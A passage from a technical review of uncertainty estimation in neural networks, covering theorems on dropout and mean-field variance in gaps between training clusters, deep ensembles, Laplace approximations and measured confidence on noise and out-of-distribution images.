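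On noisy points from a straight line, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. With a fully connected network on MNIST, Gal and colleagues matched the 98.6% accuracy of hand-tuned dropout. As the training set grew, the rates in the first two layers went to zero, while those in the later layers changed little. In a larger network that labels road scenes, learned rates gave slightly better labels and improved calibration compared with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2.

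*Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that the optimal dropout rate tends to zero with unlimited data if every input varies. The dropout distribution then collapses to a single weight vector, as a posterior should in that case. This answers the objection that the spread cannot shrink, but Osband and colleagues note that *Concrete Dropout* doesn't guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how close the method comes to exact inference.

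Learning the dropout rate also gave mixed results in the thesis's regression experiments. The variational objective usually gave better scores to rates that predicted well on test data, but under one assumption about the noise it scored a rate of 0.5 above no dropout, even though the predictions were worse. One possible explanation in the thesis is that the rate is part of the model, so changing it changes which posterior the method approximates.

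Fixed dropout rates can also distort the scale of the scores. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout compressed mutual information into a fairly narrow range, and links this to unoptimised rates. Such scores may still rank inputs usefully, but they are less suitable where their absolute size matters.

Learning the dropout rate can worsen overconfidence far along a ray. If more training data lower the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 and the units keep their 60–40 split, the slope ratio rises from 2 to 4 and the limiting confidence from 0.98 to 0.99997. At a rate of zero, only the single network remains, and its confidence tends to 1. The additional data may justify greater certainty near the training set, but each layer uses one rate for all inputs, so the masks also agree more in directions where the data provide no evidence.

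## Uncertainty in gaps between training clusters

An input can be unfamiliar even if it lies between training examples rather than far outside them. For example, a hospital might only have records of patients under 30 and over 60 when a doctor wants a prediction for a patient aged 45. An uncertainty method should be confident near each cluster and less confident in the gap between them. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that mean-field variational inference, a widely used Bayesian method, can be as confident in the middle of such a gap as it is at the data. In a second paper, the group proved that small dropout networks have the same defect.

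Most of this work concerns regression, where the variance of the output over random weights or masks measures uncertainty. The theorems also apply to each logit of a classifier.

### Mean-field variational inference

The mean-field version of variational inference, the approach behind the Bayesian justification of dropout, gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations of these Gaussians to maximise

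expected log-likelihood of the training data − KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the joint distribution of all the weights. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Each draw of the weights from q acts as a member.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that the mean-field method doubles the number of values to learn. Allowing the weights to depend on one another adds far more. For a network with 1,000 weights, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has about 500,000 variances and covariances, compared with 1,000 variances in the mean-field version.

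### Dropout variance is convex

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the output variance of a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer is convex in the input when dropout is applied to the hidden units but not to the inputs. Between any two inputs, the variance therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs.

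The proof is short. Let hidden unit i compute zᵢ(x) = uᵢ·x + vᵢ and have output weight wᵢ. A mask keeps the unit with probability 1 − p and divides its activation by 1 − p. Since the masks act on each unit independently, the variances of the units' contributions add up:

Var f(x) = p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ² max(0, zᵢ(x))².

Each squared ReLU output is zero on one side of a flat boundary and grows quadratically on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex, so on a straight line between two clusters the variance cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

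For example, take two hidden units with outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x), output weights of 1, and p = 0.5. The formula gives

Var f(x) = max(0, x)² + max(0, −x)² = x².

If the training data lie at x = −1 and x = 1, the variance is 1 at both clusters, 0 in the middle of the gap, and 100 at x = 10. The masks therefore produce different predictions at the data and very different ones far outside, but identical predictions in the middle of the gap, where there are no data to support them.

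Adding hidden units or training for longer cannot overcome this limit. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them. For fixed weights, raising the dropout rate from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the standard deviation by 4.4 at the data as well as in the gap.

With dropout on the inputs too, the variance need not be convex. Foong and colleagues proved that even then, for any set of points surrounding the origin, the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance among those points. Practitioners usually shift their data to have mean zero, so the origin often lies between clusters.

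### The bound for mean-field inference

The corresponding theorem for mean-field inference also assumes a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, with independent Gaussians over all its weights and biases. Let r be a point on the line segment between p and q. The theorem applies in either of two cases:

1. The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q.
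2. The segment crosses the plane where some input coordinate is zero at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

In both cases,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it is at most 0.14 at r. This bound is slightly looser than the one for dropout and applies to fewer lines. In one dimension, the theorem covers the whole gap between clusters at −1 and 1, but if the clusters are at −1 and 3, it covers only the part between −1 and 1.

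The proof splits the variance into two parts. The first comes from the output weights and is convex, by the same argument as for dropout. The second comes from the random input weights and is a weighted sum of the variances of the individual hidden units. Along a line that meets the conditions, a unit's variance at r is at most its variance at one end of the segment. That end is p for some units and q for others, so the bound is the sum of the variances at p and q.

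Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, point out that the bound weakens quickly away from these special lines. For a general point in a box centred on the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. Ten inputs give 1,024 corners, so the bound allows a variance inside the box of up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. This objection does not apply to two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, where the first case holds in any number of dimensions, or to dropout, whose variance is convex along every line. But with many inputs, few test points may lie between training points.

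### Why independent weights prevent a bulge

For a function to vary in a gap but stay fixed at both ends, changes in several weights must compensate for one another. For example, three hidden units with outputs max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and output weights 1, −2 and 1, form a tent-shaped function T(x). It rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 everywhere else.

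Suppose each draw multiplies all three output weights by the same random number, with mean 0 and variance 1. The output then has variance T(x)², which is 0 at the two data clusters (x = ±1) and 1 midway between them. If the three weights instead vary independently with the same individual variances, the output variance is still 0 at the left cluster and 1 at the midpoint, but it is 8 at the right cluster because the random changes no longer cancel there.

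In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues make this argument using a two-unit network, whose function has a kink where each unit switches on. Many kink positions between two data points fit the data equally well, so a good posterior should be uncertain about them. But moving a kink changes the function's value at the second data point unless other weights move too. A mean-field distribution must therefore either fit the data badly or make some weights almost certain. In practice, training tends to switch off surplus hidden units, leaving fewer weights that need a small variance.

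They tested the explanation by training a network's input weights normally and treating only the output weights as random. The variance was convex when the output weights were independent, as the proof requires, but uncertainty increased in the gap when the weights had a full covariance matrix. The hidden units were fixed in both versions, so the independence assumption caused the difference.

### Comparisons with better posteriors

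Dropout's convex variance would not be a flaw if the variance under exact Bayesian inference were also convex, as it is in Bayesian linear regression. To check this for neural networks, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in the plane. They compared the results with 250,000 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network.

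The two reference methods gave almost identical predictions, which were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident between the clusters as near the data. The model and its prior therefore imply uncertainty in the gap that these two approximations failed to capture.

The earlier paper measured the consequences on real regression datasets from the public UCI repository. For each input variable in turn, it created a "gap split" by sorting the examples by that variable, holding out the middle third as a test set and training on the outer two thirds. The table gives the average test log-likelihood (higher is better) for one-hidden-layer networks on two of the nine datasets. Linearised Laplace applies the Laplace approximation to a first-order expansion of the network.

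| Method and activation | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, ReLU | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −886 |
| Mean-field, ReLU | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,962 |
| Mean-field, tanh | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385 |
| Full-covariance variational, ReLU | −1.42 | −16.4 | 3.82 | −2.0 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

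For scale, a Gaussian prediction loses 1,800 nats if it misses the true value by 60 of its standard deviations. On the naval data, mean-field inference was among the better methods on the random split and by far the worst on the gap split. The differences on the energy data are less certain because results varied widely between splits. On the other seven datasets, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed about equally well. An empty region in one variable therefore does not always cause severe failure, but it does when the held-out examples behave very differently from the rest.

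*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) also reports that mean-field inference fails catastrophically on the energy and naval data. It finds that neural linear models, which apply Bayesian linear regression to a network's last hidden layer, express uncertainty in gaps better than mean-field inference or Monte Carlo dropout. These models keep the dependencies between output weights, like the successful version in the test above. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) also finds that variational inference and a single network fail completely on the naval gap splits.

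### Choosing data with the wrong uncertainty

Misplaced confidence matters especially in active learning, where a model's uncertainty is used to decide which examples people should label next. Foong and colleagues tested active learning on the naval dataset, which has 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five labelled examples and then, 50 times, added the example with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the error on test data, averaged over 20 runs, with random selection for comparison. Always predicting the average would give an error close to 1.

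| Method | One layer, by uncertainty | One layer, at random | Four layers, by uncertainty | Four layers, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, mean-field inference and dropout both chose much worse examples than random selection would have. Mean-field inference selected nothing from the clusters nearest the centre of the data and repeatedly picked examples from farther out. Dropout kept returning to clusters where it already had many labels, because its uncertainty there did not fall. It sometimes chose examples near the centre, so the convexity theorem explains only part of its failure.

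NeurIPS accepted the paper, but according to the meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020), the experiments supported the paper's claims only for small, low-dimensional data, and the effect reversed with the full set of about 11,000 examples.

### The reply from depth

The one-layer theorems do not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues also proved that with two or more hidden layers, a wide enough network using either mean-field Gaussians or dropout can match any continuous mean function together with any continuous non-negative variance function, to any desired accuracy, on a bounded, closed region. For dropout, the result holds at every rate strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the inputs have no dropout.

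The tent function illustrates the idea for dropout. Suppose the first hidden layer has no dropout and two units in the second layer both output T(x), with output weights 1 and −1. At p = 0.5, the mask keeps both units or drops both half of the time, so the output is 0. Otherwise the output is 2T(x) or −2T(x), with equal probability. The variance is therefore 2T(x)², which is 2 in the middle of the gap and 0 at the data. The full proof also applies dropout to the first layer and uses many redundant units to average out the noise this adds.

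Dropout on the inputs rules out such a general result at any depth. With a single input, each mask removes that input with probability p, and the network then gives the same output everywhere. If the standard deviation is below ε at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). For ε = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this bound is 0.4. With many inputs, the bound is very weak for most pairs of points because a mask rarely removes all the inputs.

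Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that mean-field networks with two sufficiently wide hidden layers can reproduce the entire predictive distribution, not just its mean and variance. They argue that independence between weights matters less in deep networks, because multiplying several layers of independent weights produces dependent effects on the output. They acknowledge that the proof does not show that training would find the right weights. A close match may need very small weight variances, which the training objective penalises heavily.

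Experiments on trained networks were less encouraging. Foong and colleagues tested networks with one to ten hidden layers along the line through the two clusters in the plane. They divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by that of each approximation, so a ratio above 1 means the approximation is overconfident. For both mean-field inference and dropout, the ratio was often around 10 between the clusters and below 1, or underconfident, at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. A prior with smaller variance reduced the overconfidence in the gap but made the methods more underconfident at the data. Results were similar for random pairs of clusters in five dimensions.

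Another experiment indicates that the training objective is part of the cause. Foong and colleagues first trained two-layer networks to match a reference prediction that was uncertain in the gap, which both methods could do. They then gradually switched to the usual objective and continued training for 100,000 steps. By the end, the uncertainty in the gap had disappeared.

Farquhar and colleagues also produced a counterexample. They sampled 750 points from each of two separate intervals of a sine curve and trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 leaky ReLU units. Its predictions in the gap were more uncertain than those of a one-layer network, but less uncertain than those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They chose the balance between prior and data from a wide range of settings and trained the network once. This proves that a deep mean-field network can express some uncertainty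 in a gap, which was their aim, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a network.

The rest of their evidence concerns other properties. In networks with about 1,000 weights, the error from assuming independent weights was large with one hidden layer and fell quickly with depth, but they measured this error in the distribution of the weights, not in the predictions. On ImageNet, methods with and without dependencies between weights had similar accuracy. In one comparison, using a 152-layer network, calibration was worse with independent weights (average error of 0.057, against 0.028 with some dependencies), although accuracy was slightly higher (80.0% against 79.1%). None of these image tests examined gaps in the training data.

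Farquhar and colleagues are right that a bound on the variance of logits does not determine a classifier's confidence. If the two clusters belong to different classes, the mean logit gap must pass through zero somewhere between them, and confidence there is low whatever the variance. The variance matters more when both clusters belong to the same class. If the mean logit gap stays at 4 and its standard deviation is at most 0.4, practically every dropout mask predicts that class throughout the gap.

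### Deep ensembles in the same gaps

The theorems do not apply to deep ensembles, because each member has its own set of weights. Training can adjust the weights within a member to compensate for one another, which independently drawn weights cannot do. The members can then pass through the same data points but differ in the gaps between them.

Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compared the methods on a one-dimensional regression problem with three separate clusters, using networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. Mean-field inference and dropout gave error bars about as wide in the gaps as at the clusters. Deep ensembles fitted the data well, and their error bars widened in the gaps and grew quickly outside the data. On a second dataset, the ensemble's error bars also widened as the points gradually thinned out, while dropout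 fitted the curve poorly outside the dense region.

The UCI gap splits gave a less clear ranking. Antorán and colleagues ranked five methods by log-likelihood on each dataset, and deep ensembles and mean-field inference both had better average ranks than dropout. Mean-field inference could rank well despite its failure on the naval data because a loss of 2,000 nats affects the average rank no more than any other last place. Average ranks are therefore useful for choosing the method that usually does best, but not for avoiding rare, extreme overconfidence.

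The wide ReLU network from the earlier disagreement calculation, with one hidden layer and no biases, shows how much ensemble members might differ in a gap between training inputs. If the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a target logit gap of 2, then in the infinite-width limit the standard deviation across members is 0 at both inputs and 0.26 at their midpoint. Dropout on the hidden layer could not produce this rise between the inputs.

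But the mean logit gap at the midpoint is 1.57, six times the standard deviation, so practically all members predict the same class. A regression ensemble would show some uncertainty here, while the members of a classification ensemble would hardly disagree. Scaling the midpoint outwards leaves the ratio at six and the ensemble's confidence tends to 1, so the same ensemble that shows extra variance in the gap becomes overconfident along a ray that starts there.

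### Gaps and rays as separate tests

Neither kind of test can stand in for the other. Consider an ensemble with equal numbers of two kinds of member, whose logit gaps are

4x + 4T(x) and 4x − 4T(x).

Both kinds of member give −4 at x = −1 and 4 at x = 1, so they classify the two clusters correctly with a confidence of 0.98. The first kind places the class boundary at −0.5 and the second at 0.5, so they predict opposite classes between those points. At the midpoint, the ensemble's confidence is 0.5 and its mutual information is 0.60 nats. But the tent is zero beyond the two clusters, so all members have slope 4 there and the ensemble's confidence tends to 1 as x moves away from the data in either direction.

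The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Let each member have the logit gap

3 + s₁ max(0, x − 1) + s₂ max(0, −x − 1),

where s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian slopes with mean zero. Between −1 and 1 both ReLU units are off, so every member gives the same class a probability of 0.95 throughout the gap. Outside, the slopes are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the confidence of a very large ensemble tends to 0.5 along both rays. The variance of this ensemble is convex, which is no obstacle to the ideal limit far from the data.

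A remedy can help with uncertainty in gaps but not with overconfidence far from the data, or the reverse. The universality theorem covers only bounded regions, so depth does not let dropout avoid the vote-share limit along a ray. Conversely, the infinite-feature extension of Kristiadi and colleagues removes asymptotic overconfidence by adding variance that grows with the cube of the distance from the origin. If the clusters lie at −1 and 1, it adds c/3 to the variance at the data and nothing at the origin, which is the midpoint of the gap.

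## Measured confidence on scaled inputs, noise and unrelated images

Theory gives the limit for a given set of slopes, but only experiments can show how often the members of a trained ensemble disagree. The measurements below come mainly from four papers written between 2019 and 2022, all co-authored by Matthias Hein. The papers use small image classifiers, and most of their comparisons between deep ensembles and single networks use only one trained ensemble per dataset, so differences of a few points may reflect chance in training.

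The papers report a model's average confidence on unfamiliar inputs and detection rates, which measure how well its confidence separates those inputs from normal ones. Besides AUROC, they use FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better.

An ensemble can be better than a single network at detecting unfamiliar inputs without being less confident on them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested MNIST classifiers on images of random pixels. A five-member ensemble was slightly more confident on these images than a single network (97.4% against 96.8%), yet its FPR95 was much lower (19.8% against 44.3%). Both models were about 99% confident on real digits, so a confidence threshold could still reject noise scored at 97%. With either model, a user who read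 97% as the probability of being right would be misled.

### Noise scaled by 2,000

The most distant inputs in these experiments are noise images, made by drawing each pixel uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by 2,000. Kristiadi and colleagues used them in their paper on Gaussian weights to test single networks and several Laplace approximations. The table compares a single network, a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights, and a Gaussian over all layers' weights that keeps some of the dependencies between them.

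| Training data | Single network: confidence | AUROC | Last layer: confidence | AUROC | All layers: confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.096 | 55.6% | 0.973 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.7% | 0.119 | 27.5% | 0.996 | 62.4% | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 0.109 | 17.4% | 1.000 | 61.8% | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 0.028 | 5.9% | 0.999 | 37.1% | 0.842 |

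The single networks behaved as Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts. They were more confident on the noise than on most real test images, so their AUROCs were far below 0.5, the value for random guessing. Temperature scaling left confidence at 98.4% or more on all four datasets.

The last-layer Gaussian worked very well on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST. It predicts by averaging over 100 random draws of the weights for each image. If every draw assigns all its probability to one class, an average confidence of 99.9% means that one draw in a thousand favors a different class from the majority, or about one draw per ten images. In a two-class problem with Gaussian slopes, this corresponds to a ratio of mean slope to standard deviation of about 3.

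The theorem for Gaussian weights covers two classes and guarantees only a limit below 1, which could be 0.999, so the MNIST result does not contradict it. But to reject noise, a user needs a limit below the confidence on ordinary inputs, and this model's average confidence on real digits was 98.4%. Randomising all the layers lowered confidence on the noise to 55.6%, so the hidden layers supplied much of the useful disagreement. However, a simpler all-layer version that treats every weight as independent still had a confidence of 84.9% and an AUROC of 0.537.

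On CIFAR-10, 17.4% is close to the lowest value that 100 draws can be expected to give. If each draw gave full probability to one of the ten classes at random, the most frequent class would get about 15% of the draws on average, because chance favors some classes over others. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it would get about 4%, compared with the measured 5.9%.

These results also benefited from tuning on noise. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussian partly to give low confidence on unscaled uniform noise, the same kind of image they then multiplied by 2,000. In their 2022 paper, they instead tuned the Laplace approximation on ordinary validation images. Its confidence on unscaled noise was then 81.9% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the single network's 82.1%. That experiment also used a different architecture and the version with independent weights, so the tuning may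 not be the only reason for the difference.

In the two-class experiments, the last-layer Gaussian lowered confidence on ordinary test images as well as far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues took the two most easily confused classes from each dataset and scaled the noise by 100. On the noise, single networks had confidences of 98.8–100%, and the last-layer Gaussian had 50.6–67.5%. On ordinary test images, the Gaussian lowered confidence from 94.5–99.9% to 66.7–80.7%.

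Regression networks gave a much clearer signal of uncertainty at this distance. In their infinite-feature paper, Kristiadi and colleagues trained small networks on tabular data and tested them on random inputs multiplied by 2,000. With a last-layer Gaussian, the standard deviation of the house-price predictions rose from 0.405 on ordinary inputs to 823 on the distant ones. For wine quality, it rose from 0.126 to 24.

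### Confidence as the scale grows

A curve of confidence against the scaling factor α shows where confidence levels off, which a test at one distance cannot show. Kristiadi and colleagues plotted such curves for real test images in the two-class problems. The confidence of single networks became very high at large α, with or without temperature scaling. With the last-layer Gaussian, confidence started high at α = 1 and settled close to 0.5.

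The infinite-feature paper repeats the test with all the classes, scaling 1,000 test images from each dataset. The last-layer Gaussian never reached an even spread over the classes. It came close on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on MNIST its confidence stayed far above the even level of 10%. Adding the random function with infinitely many ReLU units brought confidence down to the even level at a fairly small α and had little effect on the original images.

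The paper's other test of this remedy used noise scaled by 2,000 and ten draws per prediction. Adding the function to an all-layer Laplace approximation lowered average confidence from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. The ideal is 10%, but ten draws that each picked one of the ten classes at random with full confidence would give an average confidence of 27.5%. The SVHN result therefore matches complete ignorance with ten draws. For a deep ensemble of five members that picked classes the same way, the average would be 36%.

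The curves in these two papers do not include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so they test the vote-share limit only for Gaussian weights. For a five-member ensemble, the possible limits are 0.2 apart, and averaging over many images would hide these steps. A direct test would have to count how many images end at each limit.

### Uniform noise within the pixel range

Unscaled uniform noise stays within the valid range of pixel values, but it lies further from some datasets than from others. Treated as a vector of pixel values, a noise image is about 1.7 times as long as a typical MNIST digit, which is mostly black, but only about 8% longer than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

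Two of the papers compare single networks with five-member deep ensembles on this noise. Each cell gives the single network's result first and the ensemble's second.

| Training data | Confidence, Kristiadi and colleagues (infinite features) | FPR95, same paper | Confidence, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022) | FPR95, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% / 99.9% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 96.8% / 97.4% | 44.3% / 19.8% |
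| Fashion-MNIST | not tested | not tested | 85.5% / 82.3% | 81.3% / 86.3% |
| SVHN | 68.9% / 48.1% | 14.0% / 3.8% | 77.5% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.7% / 73.9% | 26.2% / 86.0% | 82.1% / 40.7% | 87.7% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.4% / 45.1% | 55.8% / 94.9% | 64.2% / 45.0% | 97.6% / 94.3% |

The ensembles clearly helped on SVHN in both papers and barely changed the confidence on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble accepted 86% of the noise in one paper and none of it in the other.

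In the infinite-feature paper, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was more confident on noise (73.9%) than the single network (64.7%). Averaging cannot have caused this, because an ensemble's confidence never exceeds the mean confidence of its members. The five members must have averaged at least 73.9%, so the single network, which was not one of them, was less confident than their average. The same holds on CIFAR-100. These two comparisons therefore reflect how much networks differ on noise more than the effect of averaging.

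The CIFAR-10 ensemble in the 2022 paper is a better example of useful disagreement. Its measured confidence was 40.7%, compared with about 82% for the single network. If the ensemble's members were about as confident as the single network and had all predicted the same class, the ensemble's confidence would also have been about 82%. The measured value lies between the 50% expected from a 3–2 split among members at 82% and the 34% expected from a 2–2–1 split.

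FPR95 exaggerates such differences on uniform noise. Random pixels average out, so a network tends to give all noise images similar confidence. The threshold is set so that 95% of the real photographs score above it. If most noise images score slightly above it too, FPR95 is close to 100%, and a moderate fall in confidence can bring it close to 0%. Across the two papers' CIFAR-10 models, FPR95 was 0% at an average confidence of 40.7%, 26% at 64.7%, 86% at 73.9% and 88% at 82.1%. The last of these models still had an AUROC of 0.930, because its confidence was lower on the noise than on most photographs.

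For MNIST, the kind of noise affected confidence far more than adding four networks to make an ensemble. The 2022 paper includes a smoother noise, made by shuffling the pixels of test images, blurring the result and stretching its contrast. On this noise, the single MNIST network had an average confidence of 12.9% and the ensemble had 12.6%, both close to the minimum of 10%. On uniform noise, the same models were about 97% confident.

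Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, also tested Monte Carlo dropout. They ran seven passes per image and used the variance of the class probabilities as the uncertainty score. For the single network and the five-member ensemble, they used confidence instead. The table gives the AUROC on uniform noise.

| Training data | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
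|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.952 | 0.879 | 0.979 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.969 | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| SVHN | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.968 | 0.810 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.933 | 0.620 | 0.366 |

Dropout was worse than the single network on every dataset. The comparison is unfair outside MNIST, because Meinke and Hein used an older architecture (VGG) for dropout, and it misclassified about twice as many CIFAR images as the single network. On MNIST both methods used the same architecture and had similar accuracy, but dropout was still worse. This may be partly because dropout was scored by the variance across passes, which is low for noise images when every pass gives the same uncertain prediction.

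The ensemble's 0.366 on CIFAR-100 means it was usually more confident on noise than on real photographs. Averaging may not be the cause here either, because the ensemble's members were trained with the original method's optional adversarial training and the single network was not.

### Noise chosen for high confidence

A random noise image shows only how a model behaves at one point. Meinke and Hein also searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the model was most certain. To choose neighbourhoods in which high confidence is clearly wrong, they used their own classifier, which combines a network with two density models:

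p(k | x) = [p_net(k | x) · d_in(x) + (1/K) · d_out(x)] / [d_in(x) + d_out(x)].

p_net is an ordinary ReLU classifier, d_in(x) estimates how common inputs like x are in the training data, and d_out(x) does the same for a large, general collection of images. Each is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and those in d_out are wider. Far from the data, d_in therefore shrinks much faster than d_out, so every class probability tends to 1/K whatever the network predicts. The formula also gives an upper bound on confidence that holds everywhere in a ball around any point.

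For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein took the largest ball in which this bound was at most 1.1/K, which is 11% for ten classes. They checked that the balls contained no training or test images. Then, for each of the other methods, they searched each ball for the point with the highest confidence, taking 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. A search succeeded if it found a point where the model was more confident than on the median test image.

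All 200 searches succeeded against the deep ensemble on each of the five datasets, as they did against the single network. The ensemble's AUROC on the resulting images was at most 0.073. The search could move to a nearby point where the ensemble's members agreed. So even an ensemble that detects most random noise can have regions close to that noise where all its members are confident without justification.

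Against dropout, between 72.5% and 100% of the searches succeeded, and the AUROC ranged from 0.086 to 0.471. This does not necessarily make dropout safer, because success meant low variance between passes rather than high confidence. Random masks also make the score noisy and may have made the search harder.

Single networks can resist this search if they are trained to. Training a network to have lower confidence in a ball around each of many unrelated images kept the search's success rate between 0% and 3.5%. No search succeeded against Meinke and Hein's own classifier, as its bound guarantees. That classifier misclassified 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

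### Unrelated images

Photographs and drawings from other collections have familiar pixel values and often familiar shapes, so they are closest to the training data. Ensembles gave modest but fairly consistent improvements on these images. The infinite-feature paper reports the average FPR95 over five OOD collections, including uniform noise. The ensemble did better than the single network on MNIST (23.0% against 28.2%) and SVHN (11.3% against 17.8%), but worse on CIFAR-10 (51.0% against 38.9%) and CIFAR-100 (74.7% against 72.2%).

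The ensemble's losses came from the uniform noise. The paper's detailed results do not average exactly to these figures, but they give the same ranking. When uniform noise is left out of those results, the ensemble and the single network are about level on CIFAR-10 (47.4% and 47.2%), and the ensemble is ahead on CIFAR-100 (69.5% against 73.2%). In the 2022 paper, the noise favored the ensemble. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 32.3%, against 52.4% for the single network, but without uniform noise the gap shrinks from 20 points to between 6 and 7. An average over a few OOD datasets can therefore depend mostly on one artificial test.

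The next table compares AUROCs for CIFAR-10 models in three papers, again with the single network first and the ensemble second.

| OOD images | Meinke and Hein | Kristiadi and colleagues (infinite features) | Kristiadi and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.958 / 0.903 | 0.957 / 0.952 | 0.956 / 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.873 / 0.882 | 0.873 / 0.901 | 0.898 / 0.913 |
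| Classrooms and other scenes | 0.919 / 0.920 | 0.918 / 0.928 | 0.918 / 0.937 |

The ensemble was better on objects and scenes in all three papers, by up to 0.028, but never on house numbers. The papers are not fully independent, because the first two may well have used the same network. Their single-network results are nearly identical, and Kristiadi and colleagues thanked Meinke for pre-trained models in their paper on Gaussian weights. The 2026 experiments with CreDRO gave similar values for standard five-member ensembles.

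Average confidence fell more consistently than detection improved. In the 2022 paper, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was 4 to 9 percentage points less confident than the single network on each of four collections of real images. Its average confidence was still 65.2% on classroom scenes and 60.8% on house numbers, although none of its ten classes was correct for either.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an ensemble's probabilities on NotMNIST letters spread out as members were added. The 2022 paper found a change in the same direction on handwritten letters, but average confidence stayed high, at 82.3% for a single MNIST network and 80.9% for a five-member ensemble. FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 30.4%. Many letters resemble digits, so the members can be expected to agree on them. On pictures of clothing, which don't resemble digits, FPR95 fell from 11.8% to 5.3%.

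Gains were larger for SVHN models, whose FPR95 on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 18.9% to 9.5%. For Fashion-MNIST models tested on grey photographs, it fell only from 87.2% to 86.6%. The ensemble of CIFAR-100 models would still have accepted 76% of CIFAR-10 photographs as normal.

Monte Carlo dropout did worse in this setting too. Meinke and Hein tested 28 combinations of training data and OOD images, including the noise, and dropout had a lower AUROC than the single network in 27. The ensemble was better than the single network in 16, worse in 10 and tied in 2. On MNIST, where dropout used the same architecture as the other methods, its AUROC was 0.820 on letters and 0.931 on clothing, compared with 0.892 and 0.974 for the single network. Meinke and Hein concluded that dropout is not useful for detecting OOD inputs. Their results support this when the variance of seven passes is used as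 the score, but they did not report how well the averaged confidence performs.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

A single network can outperform an ensemble on noise and unrelated images if it is also trained on such images. Outlier exposure adds a second, unlabeled set of images to training, and a loss that is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on them. Kristiadi and colleagues (2022) used small ImageNet photographs as the second set. The table gives the average FPR95 over all the OOD collections they tested.

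| Training data | Single network | Deep ensemble | Single network with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.7% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 22.4% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 32.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 73.3% | 54.0% |

Although the added images were photographs, the exposed networks also rejected all the uniform noise, with average confidences between 10% and 13% on the ten-class datasets. When the added images were blurred noise instead of photographs, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 26.7% of the uniform noise and the CIFAR-100 network accepted 73.3%.

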